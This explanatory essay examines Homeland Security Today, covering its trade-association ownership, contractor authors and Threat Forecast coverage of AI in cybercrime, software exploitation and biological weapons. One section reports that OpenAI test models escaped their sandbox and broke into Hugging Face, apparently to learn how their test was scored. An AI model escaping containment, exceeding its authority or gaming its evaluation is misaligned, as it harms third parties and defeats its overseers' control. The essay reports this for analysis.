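# Homeland Security Today (HSToday) and its coverage of AI threats

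## Who owns, writes and reads HSToday

Homeland Security Today (HSToday) is an American news and opinion website for people who work in homeland security, a field that includes border control, airport screening, counterterrorism, disaster response and the protection of power, water and computer networks. The central agency is the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. HSToday began in 2004 as a for-profit magazine. Since 2017 it has belonged to the Government Technology & Services Coalition (GTSC), a trade association of companies that sell to DHS and other security agencies. Former officials, consultants and company executives write much of its commentary, including a yearly Threat Forecast that describes artificial intelligence both as a danger and as a tool for security agencies.

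### From magazine to association outlet

Under its founding editor, David Silverberg, HSToday was a trade magazine with some standing among its peers. According to its *About Us* page, it has won 20 awards from the American Society of Business Publication Editors (ASBPE). The awards it dates, from 2010 and 2011, were for series on the southern border, well before the present owner took over.

GTSC bought the outlet from 5T Ventures in autumn 2017. It announced the purchase on October 31, though HSToday's own history dates it to November, and relaunched the site in February 2018. The new management wanted a different kind of writer. In the press release, *Government Technology & Services Coalition Acquires Homeland Security Today Magazine*, then-editor-in-chief Justin Hienz described the staff as "security practitioners and analysts first, not journalists."

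HSToday calls itself a non-profit media platform, which is accurate but easy to misread. GTSC is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category for business associations that are exempt from income tax and exist to advance their members' trade. They are not charities, and they may lobby for their members without the legal limits placed on charities. Most non-profit newsrooms in the United States are 501(c)(3) organisations, a category for charitable and educational bodies.

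Kristina Tanasichuk founded GTSC in 2011, after several heads of small companies asked how they could band together in a crowded market. By the end of 2018 it had more than 200 members. Most of its core members are small and mid-sized contractors. It runs one group for firms with revenue under $2.5 million and another for mid-sized firms. In 2019 the mid-sized group had 55 members, with revenue between $25 million and just under $1 billion. The 2018 member list also includes some very large companies, among them Accenture, Deloitte, Leidos and Northrop Grumman. Members get briefings from agency officials and introductions to possible partners, and GTSC presses their case with Congress and the departments. In June 2019 the Transportation Security Administration, the part of DHS that screens air passengers, held its annual industry day with GTSC (TSA 2019).

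GTSC, a trade association, bought HSToday "to increase the voice and reach of our membership," according to its *About Us* page. In a 2026 pitch to prospective members, GTSC promised them visibility on the site through advertising, a free job board and "thought leadership", meaning articles and talks in which a company's staff display their expertise. The 2017 press release instead emphasized giving the homeland security community facts and context that other outlets leave out. The two aims are partly compatible, since a site that nobody found useful would give the members no reach, but they will sometimes conflict. When they do, Tanasichuk has to decide between them, because she is both chief executive of GTSC and executive editor of HSToday. She has 25 years of experience in lobbying and advocacy on Capitol Hill, according to her own biography.

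### How many readers, and which ones

GTSC describes the audience as officials with homeland security duties in federal, state and local government, and executives at the companies that support them. The size of that audience is less clear. Tanasichuk's biography, which appears beneath both the *HSToday Expert Threat Forecast* for 2024 and the *2025 Homeland Security Threat Forecast*, credits her with raising readership to "over one million hits per month."

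A hit is one request to a web server for one file, not a visit by one reader. When a browser opens an article, it requests the text and then each photograph, logo, script and advertisement separately, so one person opening one page can easily produce dozens of hits.

GTSC's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists about 677,000 users, 836,000 sessions (separate visits) and nearly 1.2 million page views for 2019. That is roughly 100,000 page views a month, and fewer than two per user over the year. The user count probably overstates the number of people, because web statistics generally count browsers, so someone who reads on an office computer and a phone counts twice. In the report's opening letter, Tanasichuk wrote that over one million people had viewed HSToday's pieces, which matches the number of page views but not the number of users.

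Not all of these visitors worked in homeland security. Two stories about ISIS, one on threats to Fourth of July celebrations and one on wildfire as a terror tactic, drew 83,552 page views because the Drudge Report, a popular news aggregator, linked to them. Those views were about 7 percent of the year's total, and most presumably came from the general public.

The site may well have grown since. In its 2026 membership pitch, GTSC claims over 2 million readers a year, which would be three times the 2019 count of users, and says 70 percent of them are from government. It doesn't explain there how it got either number, and ordinary web statistics don't record a visitor's employer. All these figures come from GTSC, which has members and advertisers to attract, so it seems reasonable to treat them as upper limits.

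There is better evidence about what kind of people read HSToday than about how many do. Over 5,000 people signed up for its free newsletters in the first year after the relaunch. GTSC reports that the FBI's daily news bulletin regularly carried HSToday's stories in 2019, and that a fusion center in western Pennsylvania, an office where police and federal agencies pool information on threats, circulated one of them in an intelligence brief. Virginia Fusion Center's *CTAware May 2025* (2025), a newsletter on counterterrorism, provides slight evidence of professional interest from outside GTSC, as its training notices included a summit that HSToday held with George Mason University. HSToday seems to have a modest professional readership that includes some people in law enforcement and intelligence.

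### What HSToday publishes

By far the largest group of articles carries no writer's name. By July 2026, Homeland Security Today had credited 28,016 articles to "Homeland Security Today". If all of them date from the 2018 relaunch or later, that is about nine a day, including weekends; if the count includes older archives, the pace was slower. A small newsroom would struggle to report nine original stories a day, so many of these articles may be agency press releases or summaries of other people's work, but the total doesn't show how many.

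Some of the site's articles are announcements from the association that owns it, such as Homeland Security Today's *GTSC Welcomes Monica Padron-Harris to Strategic Advisory Board*. The site also runs news of company appointments. GW Engineering (2025), the engineering school of George Washington University, quoted an HSToday item about a graduate who had become a partner at the consulting firm Guidehouse. HSToday also publishes original reporting, including the two ISIS stories of 2019. Its managing editor in the years after the purchase, Bridget Johnson, was an experienced journalist who had worked at *The Hill* and the *Rocky Mountain News*.

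Signed contributor pieces are opinion and analysis, and their value depends on what the author knows. Homeland Security Today's *The Editors* page groups the people who write them into visiting editors, columnists, contributors and an editorial board that advises the editors. It says all the board's members have been "Secretaries or heads of major homeland security agencies", but at least three held senior posts below that level. Jennifer Ewbank, who writes on AI, was a deputy director of the CIA. Kenneth Bible was chief information security officer at DHS, and Ann Dunkin was chief information officer at the Department of Energy.

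For the annual Threat Forecast, the editors ask board members, columnists and invited experts what worries them most about the coming year, and publish the answers in three parts. One part always deals with terrorism and one with technology. The third was called internal threats in 2024, multidimensional threats in 2025 and systemic risks in 2026. A typical entry is a few paragraphs long, sometimes an excerpt with a link to a longer version, and ends with the author's present and past positions. The entries are closer to short opinion columns than to forecasts in the technical sense. None of the 24 entries in the three technology parts, as they appear in the collections, gives a probability for what it predicts, which makes it hard to check afterwards who was right.

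GTSC has also built an events business around HSToday's writing. HSToday has run webinars for law enforcement officers with the FBI and with DHS's cybersecurity agency, and in February 2026 it held its first in-person panel with authors of the forecast. It also gives awards, choosing the winners from hundreds of public nominations. The 2024 winners on GTSC's *JANUARY 22-23 : BORDERSECURITY* page include a contracting officer at Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency that polices the border, who took a new prize for excellence in buying artificial intelligence. Companies can sponsor the ceremony or buy a table at it, so firms that sell to the government help pay for an event that honours some of the officials who buy for it. The platinum sponsor in 2025 was Amivero, a government contractor.

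### The Guidehouse count

Possible slant is a greater concern in Homeland Security Today's *2026 Homeland Security Threat Forecast* than in its earlier forecasts. Guidehouse staff wrote four of the seven pieces in Part II, which covers emerging technology. Patricia Cogswell wrote on policy frameworks, Doug Cook on criminals' use of AI, Daniel Odom on police drones, and Donna Roy and Michael Eder together on identity and fake content. These five were among the part's eight authors. Guidehouse's share of authors was different in the technology parts of the two earlier forecasts.

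| Forecast | Pieces | By Guidehouse staff | Other organisations in the authors' credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 1 | The Chertoff Group, Virginia's human resources department |
| 2025 | 12 | 1 | Optiv Security, Flashpoint, Center for Internet Security, SRI Group, Port of Long Beach, DRONERESPONDERS, Department of Defense, National Intelligence University |
| 2026 | 7 | 4 | Andaman Strategic Advisors |

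Roy wrote Guidehouse's only piece in 2024 and its only piece in 2025. The firm's share of the pieces went from a fifth to a twelfth and then to more than half, while the other authors came from fewer employers. This count excludes the terrorism parts and the third parts, which could look quite different.

Guidehouse has a direct interest in what DHS buys. It competes for the department's contracts, and in 2025 it protested a Customs and Border Protection solicitation. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears such disputes, dismissed the protest, according to its *Guidehouse Inc. (70B04C24Q00000009)* (2025). Guidehouse also takes part in GTSC. The association's member lists for 2018 and 2019 do not include it, but Homeland Security Today's *The 2025 GTSC Members and Strategic Advisor of the Year* lists it among the Member Award winners, as Mentor of the Year.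 Mentors are companies that join GTSC to find and help smaller partners. The citation thanks Guidehouse for its advice, for its part in HSToday's editorial board and for sharing expertise through articles, events and the "HSToday Threat Assessment", another name for the forecast.

The citation does not mention money. GTSC thanked Accenture, Deloitte, RELI Group and Acuity by name for sponsoring its 2024 border and cybersecurity events, and Guidehouse was not among them. This is no evidence that Guidehouse paid for its four places. It may have them because it hires many former officials of the kind HSToday invites, and because one of its partners already sits on the board.

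Cogswell's career shows how this happens. The programme for the 2019 industry day listed her as a speaker in her role as TSA's acting deputy administrator. She joined Guidehouse in September 2020 and became a partner in 2022. She now sits on HSToday's editorial board and, according to GTSC's *Strategic Alliances* page, is one of the association's strategic advisors. These ties are public, and HSToday prints each author's employer beside the piece, but readers have to work out for themselves how the employer's business relates to the subject. Odom, for instance, welcomes a new FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, that will train police to counter hostile drones. According to his biography, much further down the page, he leads all of Guidehouse's FBI-related work in Huntsville and oversees the development of training venues there. The biography does not link Guidehouse to that particular centre,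 but the article's subject is closely related to the firm's business.

The more general worry is that an outlet owned by contractors, and drawing many of its experts from them, has little incentive to commission articles arguing that a threat is small or that an agency should buy nothing.

HSToday's claim to be nonpartisan holds up fairly well. Its 2019 editorial board included Michael Chertoff, who ran DHS under George W. Bush, Peter Neffenger, who ran TSA under Barack Obama, and Thomas Homan, who led Immigration and Customs Enforcement under Donald Trump. It does publish authors who take sides. In the 2025 forecast, Charles Werner, a retired fire chief, blamed "the deliberate opening of the southern border" for letting in gang members. A year later, Dunkin wrote that the government had lost focus during the mass layoffs of early 2025.

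The contributors also have experience that few general news outlets could assemble. Odom spent more than 32 years at the FBI. Ewbank ran the CIA's digital innovation work from 2019 to early 2024, after four tours as a chief of station abroad. Roy led the DHS effort to expand use of the secure network through which police and emergency managers share information, and was supporting its operations during the 2013 Super Bowl blackout. People with such careers know how an agency behaves under pressure and how long its purchasing takes. Their expertise in AI is less certain. The credit lines of the eight authors in the 2026 technology part list posts in security, investigation, consulting and information technology, but none in AI research.

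## AI in the hands of hackers, fraudsters and terrorists

Most contributors to the Threat Forecast think AI gives criminals and hostile states few new aims or methods, but makes the old methods faster, cheaper and more convincing. In Homeland Security Today's technology forecast for 2026, Ann Dunkin expected "the same threats we saw in 2025 – just more of them."

That has large consequences. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Criminals used to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spending hours on a good message to one person. A language model can write a million good messages at very little cost, without the clumsy grammar that used to give many of them away. Since a fraudster needs only a few victims, slightly better messages, sent many more times, could produce a lot more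 theft.

### What the contributors predicted

In Homeland Security Today's technology forecast for 2025, Jennifer Ewbank wrote that attackers were using generative AI to make deepfakes, improve phishing and automate the writing of malware (software that damages or spies on computers). Ewbank also warned about "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use at work without approval. These tools can expose information even without an attacker, because an official who pastes a sensitive document into a public chatbot sends it outside the agency.

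Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that supports state and local governments, pointed to AI models built for crime, such as WormGPT and DarkBard. He expected many more, including some for drug and human trafficking. He considered ransomware, which criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment, a greater threat to schools, local governments and small businesses than to well-resourced federal agencies.

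Andrew Borene of Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, gave the only figure on attackers' use of AI in either year's technology forecast. Flashpoint's analysts estimated that more than 70 percent of phishing campaigns in 2024 "may have incorporated AI-generated content". Borene's entry doesn't explain how the analysts recognised AI text, which is hard to do with a short email. Borene added that AI made the campaigns significantly more effective, but showing that would require comparing how often people fall for messages written with and without AI, which the estimate doesn't do.

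By 2026 the emphasis had moved from better messages to synthetic identities. In Ewbank's description, their documents, voice, face and online history all support one another, so an official who checks one against another finds nothing wrong. According to Ewbank, sellers on hidden online markets began offering these identities as a service during 2025, much as others already sold malware. A buyer with no technical skill could use one to claim benefits, get a job with a government contractor or impersonate an official in an emergency. Ewbank advises requiring several independent kinds of proof before any high-consequence action and testing staff with simulated impersonations. This seems sensible for changing a supplier's bank details but is harder to apply in disaster relief, where extra checks also delay help to people who need it.

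Doug Cook, a former FBI section chief, made the broadest claims, writing that drug cartels already rely on AI-supported communications and synthetic identities, that fraud rings overseas use cloned voices on an industrial scale, and that criminal networks use AI to design new variants of drugs. His entry contains no cases, figures or sources to support these claims. The claim about drug design needs evidence most, because Cook also describes traffickers evading the law by mixing fentanyl with other compounds, which doesn't require AI. Bob Kolasky, a former federal cybersecurity official, was more cautious in the third part of Homeland Security Today's 2026 forecast, listing AI with drones and 3D printing as technologies that make sophisticated attacks easier to develop.

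Dunkin expected more impersonation by phone, by video and in entirely fake online meetings. In one of the few predictions specific enough to check, Dunkin said that in 2026 defenders would find another advanced persistent threat inside American infrastructure, comparable to Salt Typhoon, the intrusion into US telephone networks that came to light in 2024. Dunkin thought the likely places were the federal government, the country's 50,000 water utilities, most of which have few or no cybersecurity staff, and its 5,000 energy utilities.

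### The World Cup scenario

In Homeland Security Today's *HSToday Threat Forecast 2026*, Donna Roy and Michael Eder describe a hypothetical attack in more detail than the other contributors do. They imagine the opening match of the 2026 men's football World Cup, a tournament of 104 matches at 16 venues in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The ticketing system locks up, the lines at the gates stop moving, and broadcast feeds flicker. Convincing fake videos of a panicking crowd spread across social media, and within minutes public safety is at risk.

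Roy and Eder drew on the Super Bowl blackout of February 3, 2013, when the power failed at the Superdome in New Orleans early in the second half and the stadium stayed dark for 34 minutes. Police, emergency managers and cybersecurity staff shared updates over the Homeland Security Information Network, a DHS network with strong logins that Roy was supporting at the time. They used it to establish that the outage was neither a cyberattack nor terrorism, and to stay in touch with the stadium's staff. Roy and Eder worry that a similar blackout today would come with a flood of fake content, and that officials without such a network would struggle to tell the public, or each other, what was true.

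Their remedy starts with logins. Many organisations protect accounts with a password and a texted code, but a fake login page can ask the victim for both and pass them to the real site before the code expires. Roy and Eder want government staff and contractors to use smart cards, and everyone else to use passkeys. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. At each login, the website sends a fresh challenge and the device signs it with the key, which never leaves the device. The passkey works only with the site where the user set it up, so a lookalike site gets nothing it can reuse.

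They also propose digitally signed credentials for workers, which any agency or foreign partner could check without building a special connection to the issuer. Customs and Border Protection has been piloting them. Finally, they want agencies to sign their photographs, videos and announcements under the C2PA technical standard, which attaches a tamper-evident record of who made a file, when, and how it was later edited. Agencies would choose their signed channels and approve release procedures before a crisis, and train spokespeople to tell the public how to verify a message.

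These measures would help with only part of the scenario. Passkeys would stop attackers who reached the ticketing system with stolen logins, but not those who exploited a flaw in its software. A signature can show that a police announcement is real, but a missing signature can't show that a video of a stampede is fake, because most genuine spectator videos would be unsigned too. The public benefits only if broadcasters and social media platforms keep the record attached and display it.

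The 2013 blackout is good evidence for the plan's trusted network for officials, but weaker evidence for the rest of the plan because there was no attacker that night. The opening match was also in Mexico City, outside DHS's authority. This strengthens the case for credentials that work across borders, but makes an American network a less obvious basis for the response.

The tournament is a poor test of the scenario because Roy and Eder only call such an attack possible, which could be true even if every match went smoothly. The idea was also not new, since Borene had written a year earlier that the 2022 World Cup faced possible disruption of its ticketing and logistics.

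### Terrorism without AI

Several of the contributors on terrorism also worried about the World Cup. The editors' introduction, which appears in all three parts of the 2026 forecast, names the "accelerating role" of AI and drones as a theme of the assessments, but none of the entries in the terrorism part, as Homeland Security Today published it, mentions AI. The contributors write about bot networks, secure messaging apps and online recruitment. Mahmut Cengiz, a terrorism researcher at George Mason University, doesn't mention AI in the longer version of his entry in *HSToday Threat Forecast 2026* either, although he discusses drones and online extremist networks at some length.

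The omission is defensible because these authors expect attacks with vehicles, knives, guns and simple bombs, and AI adds little to a knife attack. AI could matter more for recruitment, because a chatbot can keep up persuasive conversations with far more people than a human recruiter can. Dexter Ingram, a former State Department official, wrote that the path from curious browsing to violence has shortened from over a year to months. He attributes this to online communities that tell struggling young men whom to blame, and does not mention AI.

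### Mythos and the flood of software flaws

In April 2026, a few months after these forecasts, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. According to Alger (2026) in *Security Magazine*, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to CIS's *What States Need to Know About Mythos* (2026), the first group included Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, which were given access so that they could repair their software before hackers discovered the same flaws.

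In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, David Mussington argued against a White House proposal to vet AI models like Mythos before release. Mussington led infrastructure security at CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, until January 2024. He argued that the capability lies less in the model than in the "harness", the software that gives it tools, divides work among several copies of it and checks the results.

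Mussington divides an automated attack into four tasks: spotting a flaw in a piece of code, scanning a very large program for flaws, building and testing an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in), and carrying out the whole attack. He argues that models anyone can download can already do the first three, or could with little extra work. His main evidence is AgentFlow, a research project that put a middling open model in a good harness and found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Google confirmed all ten, two of which were critical.

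This is good evidence about finding flaws, but weaker evidence about exploiting them. Mussington also reports that in a test with the Firefox browser, Mythos built working exploits 181 times, compared with twice for the previous generation of model, so the choice of model evidently still matters a great deal for building exploits. In its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation Epoch AI similarly found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

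A seven-month lead gives defenders little time. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs noted that the leading laboratories can put filters in front of dangerous capabilities, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Teruel expected hackers to spend the next few months making their existing operations cheaper and faster rather than developing new techniques. HSToday's contributors hold a very similar view. Rose's organisation, CIS, went a little further in May, arguing in a webinar announcement, *The Myth of Mythos* (2026), that AI "does not fundamentally change the security challenge", since most of the flaws it finds are of known types.

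Mussington's stronger point is that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large technology and security companies, which left small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals without access. These are the organisations Dunkin and Rose worried about. Mussington wants the federal agencies responsible for each sector to extend access to them. He also identifies industrial control systems, which run pumps, valves and turbines, as one area where defenders still had time. In realistic attacks on these systems, the leading models completed an average of 1.3 steps out of 7. Mussington proposes that the government move from monitoring to active defence when the models reach 4 steps. The 1.3 figure dates from about May 2026, so it may already be too low.

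Access alone may not help a utility that has nobody to install the fixes. Even Glasswing has found flaws faster than software maintainers have fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (*Infosecurity Magazine*, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

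The wider record for 2026 also seems to show "more of the same". By mid-November, the year's total of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, as the French technology site Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, against fewer than 700 the year before. This doesn't mean that the damage doubled, because one flaw in a very common program can do more harm than hundreds in obscure ones.

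We would learn less about AI from finding one of Dunkin's hidden intruders, because Dunkin expected them to get in through poorly secured internet-connected devices, which doesn't require AI. A year without a discovery would not refute the prediction either, since these intruders try to stay hidden. A case from Mexico is more relevant to AI. In May 2026 Small Wars Journal listed a report that Dragos, an industrial security company, had documented the first strike on water infrastructure made with help from a language model. The case shows attackers using AI against the kind of target Dunkin considered weakest, though it happened outside the United States and was not clearly a long-term intrusion.

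### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, but it did not know whose model was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI said that models it had been testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and carried out the breach. The models had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

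No one at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring their test.

This does not fit the contributors' picture of AI as a tool in the hands of a human enemy. No entry in the 2026 forecast, as it appears in the three collections, mentions an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it, and neither does any entry in the technology part for 2025. Ewbank's shadow AI comes closest, but there the AI does what it is asked by an employee who is breaking the rules.

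An older HSToday article, reposted on a forum of the trade association CompTIA, listed "misaligned objectives", meaning goals that differ from what people intended, among the main long-term risks of AI. In *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, an HSToday column published by January 2026, Mark Bailey, who chairs the AI and cyber department at the National Intelligence University, imagines an AI system that balances the load on a power grid. During a heat wave unlike any in its training data, the system calculates that cutting off a whole region is the best choice, and this sets off further failures. Bailey assumes that the AI will sometimes be wrong, so he recommends manual overrides, tests under extreme conditions, detailed logs and strict regulation.

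Bailey's grid system makes a bad decision while doing its assigned job. OpenAI's agents are a harder problem for his safeguards because they went outside their job and broke into another company. A manual override works only if the operator notices that something is wrong, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source.

HSToday appears to have published little or nothing of its own about the break-in, though a short notice would be easy to miss among the site's thousands of unsigned items. Other outlets for government readers quickly saw its relevance. In August, Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) quoted former officials and security experts who thought that ageing systems, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into federal networks. *US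 is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, urged chief executives in September to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure.

For the organisation under attack, the forecasters' mistake about the source may matter less than it seems. Experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argued that established security controls can manage most of the risk from AI agents. Stronger logins or faster repairs should hinder an intruder whether or not a person sent it. The mistake matters more for the government, because sanctions and indictments may deter a hostile state or a criminal gang but are of little use against an agent that nobody sent. In that case, the government can instead influence the people who built the system and were supposed to contain it,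 but none of the forecast's contributors named them as a source of attacks.

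## AI and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

HSToday has published far less on AI and weapons of mass destruction than on AI and cyberattacks. A search of the site by subject turns up a summary of another journal's article, some older work on biotechnology, many agency announcements, and a few sentences in the Threat Forecasts, but no original reporting on how AI might help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

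### Articles on biological weapons

Homeland Security Today's *A New Age of Bioterror*, which has no named author, summarizes an article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, on the possibility that terrorists could one day engineer viruses to suit their aims. The summary probably dates from 2022, since it places the start of the Covid pandemic a little more than two years earlier. It lists the topics covered in each part of the article and links to the original. It explains that gene-editing tools can serve both medicine and weapons, but does not give the article's conclusions about the danger. It names computer science and automation among the technologies that are changing biology, but does not mention AI.

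HSToday's most substantial article on the subject is an older one, *DIY Bio*, which probably dates from 2017. In it, Daniel Gerstein of the research organisation RAND, a former acting head of DHS's science directorate, asked whether amateur biologists could cause a disaster by accident or on purpose. He found that most amateurs did simple experiments with harmless material, often in shared community laboratories. In a study he cited, fewer than 6 percent worked on projects that would need precautions against disease. The FBI kept in touch with the laboratories through coordinators in its 56 field offices, and Gerstein knew of no direct threat so far. He still expected the danger to grow, because complicated work in biology was coming to require less training and laboratory skill. People now make a very similar argument about AI.

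The same page carries an article by Anthony Kimery, then HSToday's editor-in-chief, about companies that make DNA to order. Kimery described voluntary draft federal guidelines that asked these companies to screen their orders and look for suspicious customers. The article seems to date from about 2009, since Kimery describes a March 2007 cover story on engineered pathogens as more than two years old. Much of the article is long quotations from official documents, but Kimery was covering the issue years before most general news outlets took an interest.

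Judging by their headlines, more recent items in Homeland Security Today's section on weapons of mass destruction appear to be mostly agency and court news. Those listed for 2023 include international reports on nuclear safety in Ukraine and news of a new head for the FBI directorate that deals with these weapons. Of 19 headlines in a later list, from about September 2024 to early 2025, six concern the anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Only two are clearly about weapons of mass destruction, one on a criminal case in Nashville and the other an opinion piece on Iran's nuclear programme. None of the headlines connects AI with these weapons. The closest is an opinion piece from about 2018, listed as *Biosecurity Evolving as Cyber Threats Converge*.

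### A few sentences in three forecasts

In 2024 Homeland Security Today's editors listed biological threats among the dangers that were still increasing. The forecast has one entry on the subject, by J.T. O'Brien and Asha George of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials that campaigns for stronger defences against disease and biological attack. Writing in the third part of that year's forecast, they discussed laboratory accidents, foreign weapons programmes and diseases of farm animals at some length, but mentioned AI in only two sentences. They expected AI's growing power to complicate the security of biological information, and warned that biological data, human health, and computing and AI are becoming so closely connected that a security breach in one will have far-reaching effects in the others.

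George and O'Brien wrote again in 2025, with a colleague, Robert Bradley. This time they gave AI one sentence, in the third part of a Homeland Security Today series, calling its convergence with the life sciences an increasing threat. They didn't explain how the threat works or how large it is. The same part has one sentence on contamination from outer space and considerably more on air filters and masks.

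Eric Byer, who heads the trade association of American chemical distributors, made a more specific claim in the same collection. He wrote that criminals have become skilled at impersonating legitimate companies to buy chemicals, and often use AI to do it. He reported that theft by deception had risen by 700 percent in some parts of the country, but gave no starting figure, so the number of thefts could still be small. He was writing mainly about stolen goods and late deliveries, and didn't say that any of the chemicals went into weapons.

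Byer's remedy does concern weapons. He wants Congress to revive the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a DHS programme that set security rules for sites holding dangerous chemicals until Congress let it lapse in 2023. The programme would be useful with or without AI. His request is also somewhat more persuasive because trade associations more often ask for less regulation than for more.

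By 2026 these brief mentions had stopped. None of the seven pieces on emerging technology, as Homeland Security Today printed them, discusses AI and biological weapons. Doug Cook's remark about criminals designing new drugs comes closest. The terrorism part does not discuss chemical or biological weapons. In the part on systemic risks, Robin Champ includes "biological risks" in a long list of pressures on government, but that part, as printed, contains nothing more about them.

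Lack of expertise doesn't explain this. According to the biographies beneath the forecasts, Champ once led a project on countering weapons of mass destruction at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Dexter Ingram, who wrote about young men and online extremism, had been deputy director of the State Department office that works to keep such weapons from terrorists. Jennifer Ewbank, who wrote about synthetic identities, told a conference that she was "very concerned about the application of AI in biological weapons", according to The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*.

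The format probably explains more of the omission in 2026. Contributors have only a few paragraphs each, so they tend to choose one subject, and nobody is responsible for making sure that the collection covers every serious danger. The Commission's staff wrote the sentences about AI and biology in both earlier years, but they did not contribute in 2026. The omission therefore does not show that HSToday's experts think the danger has passed.

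### The DHS report of 2024

The largest gap in HSToday's coverage concerns DHS, its central subject. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the department to write a report on AI and CBRN threats, which it delivered to the White House in April 2024 and published that June. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), the department warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping hostile people plan and carry out attacks. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the department also found AI could strengthen the country's defences against disease and biological attack.

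DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. According to FedScoop, a government technology news site, the office said part of the risk came from AI companies, which took different approaches to safety and did not all have access to experts on chemical and biological threats. The office also pointed to known weaknesses in biological and chemical security rules.

Its recommendations for how the government might respond included requiring further credentials from people who use high-risk scientific databases, so that fewer strangers could reach the most sensitive material. It also recommended setting standards for which language model answers are "unacceptably dangerous". Without a common standard, each company has to decide for itself what its model should refuse, and a company without specialists may decide badly. Such a standard would have less effect on models that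 people have already downloaded and can alter.

A search found no HSToday article on this report, though it may have missed a short notice. The absence is surprising because HSToday follows DHS every day and regularly carries its announcements. The report would have been useful to HSToday's readers, some of whom run the laboratories, police units and health departments that would have to respond to an attack.

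### How much AI helps an attacker

Specialists disagree on this subject, and a writer covering it would have to convey that. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the case for concern in August 2025 in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. CSIS notes that weapons of mass destruction have always been expensive and complicated to build, which has protected the United States because most people who want to kill at random lack the expertise. AI could weaken that protection by giving expert advice to such people, whom CSIS calls "evil morons". CSIS's remedies include a system that would sort DNA orders into tiers of risk by what the ordered sequence does, which would also spare companies some effort on harmless orders. This is a more elaborate version of the screening that Kimery wrote about.

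Al Mauroni, a long-standing writer on defence against these weapons, thinks the fear is overdone. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* responds to writers who want AI companies to test whether their models could help with smaller biological attacks, separately from whether they could help start a pandemic. These writers also want the companies and the government to share what they know about threats and the models. Mauroni doubted that such partnerships would ever happen. Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle, since an attacker must still obtain materials, make the weapon and use it effectively, which takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

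The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives the sceptics some support. In the 1990s the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it had hoped. The case is less reassuring if the cult failed because it lacked good advice, which a language model can offer. Unlike a textbook, a model can also answer follow-up questions and help someone work out why an attempt failed.

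How much AI matters probably depends on the weapon. It seems to matter least for nuclear weapons, at least for terrorists, because the main obstacle is the material, which governments guard closely and no chatbot can supply. With chemicals, Byer's entry suggests that AI may help a criminal more with posing as a genuine customer than with the chemistry. Biological weapons are the hardest case to judge because the materials are more widely available and skill has been a larger part of the barrier. In his article, Gerstein saw that barrier falling for reasons unrelated to AI.

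The evidence has also changed since DHS wrote its report. Mary Ellen Callahan, who then led the office responsible for it, spoke at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech's *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America's Worst Day*, AI was not yet advanced enough to help an average person build a weapon of mass destruction, though federal agencies knew that this could change. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. This doesn't show that the models would, but it makes Callahan's reassurance unreliable today. Mauroni's point about practical skill holds up better, since a person still has to do the laboratory work.

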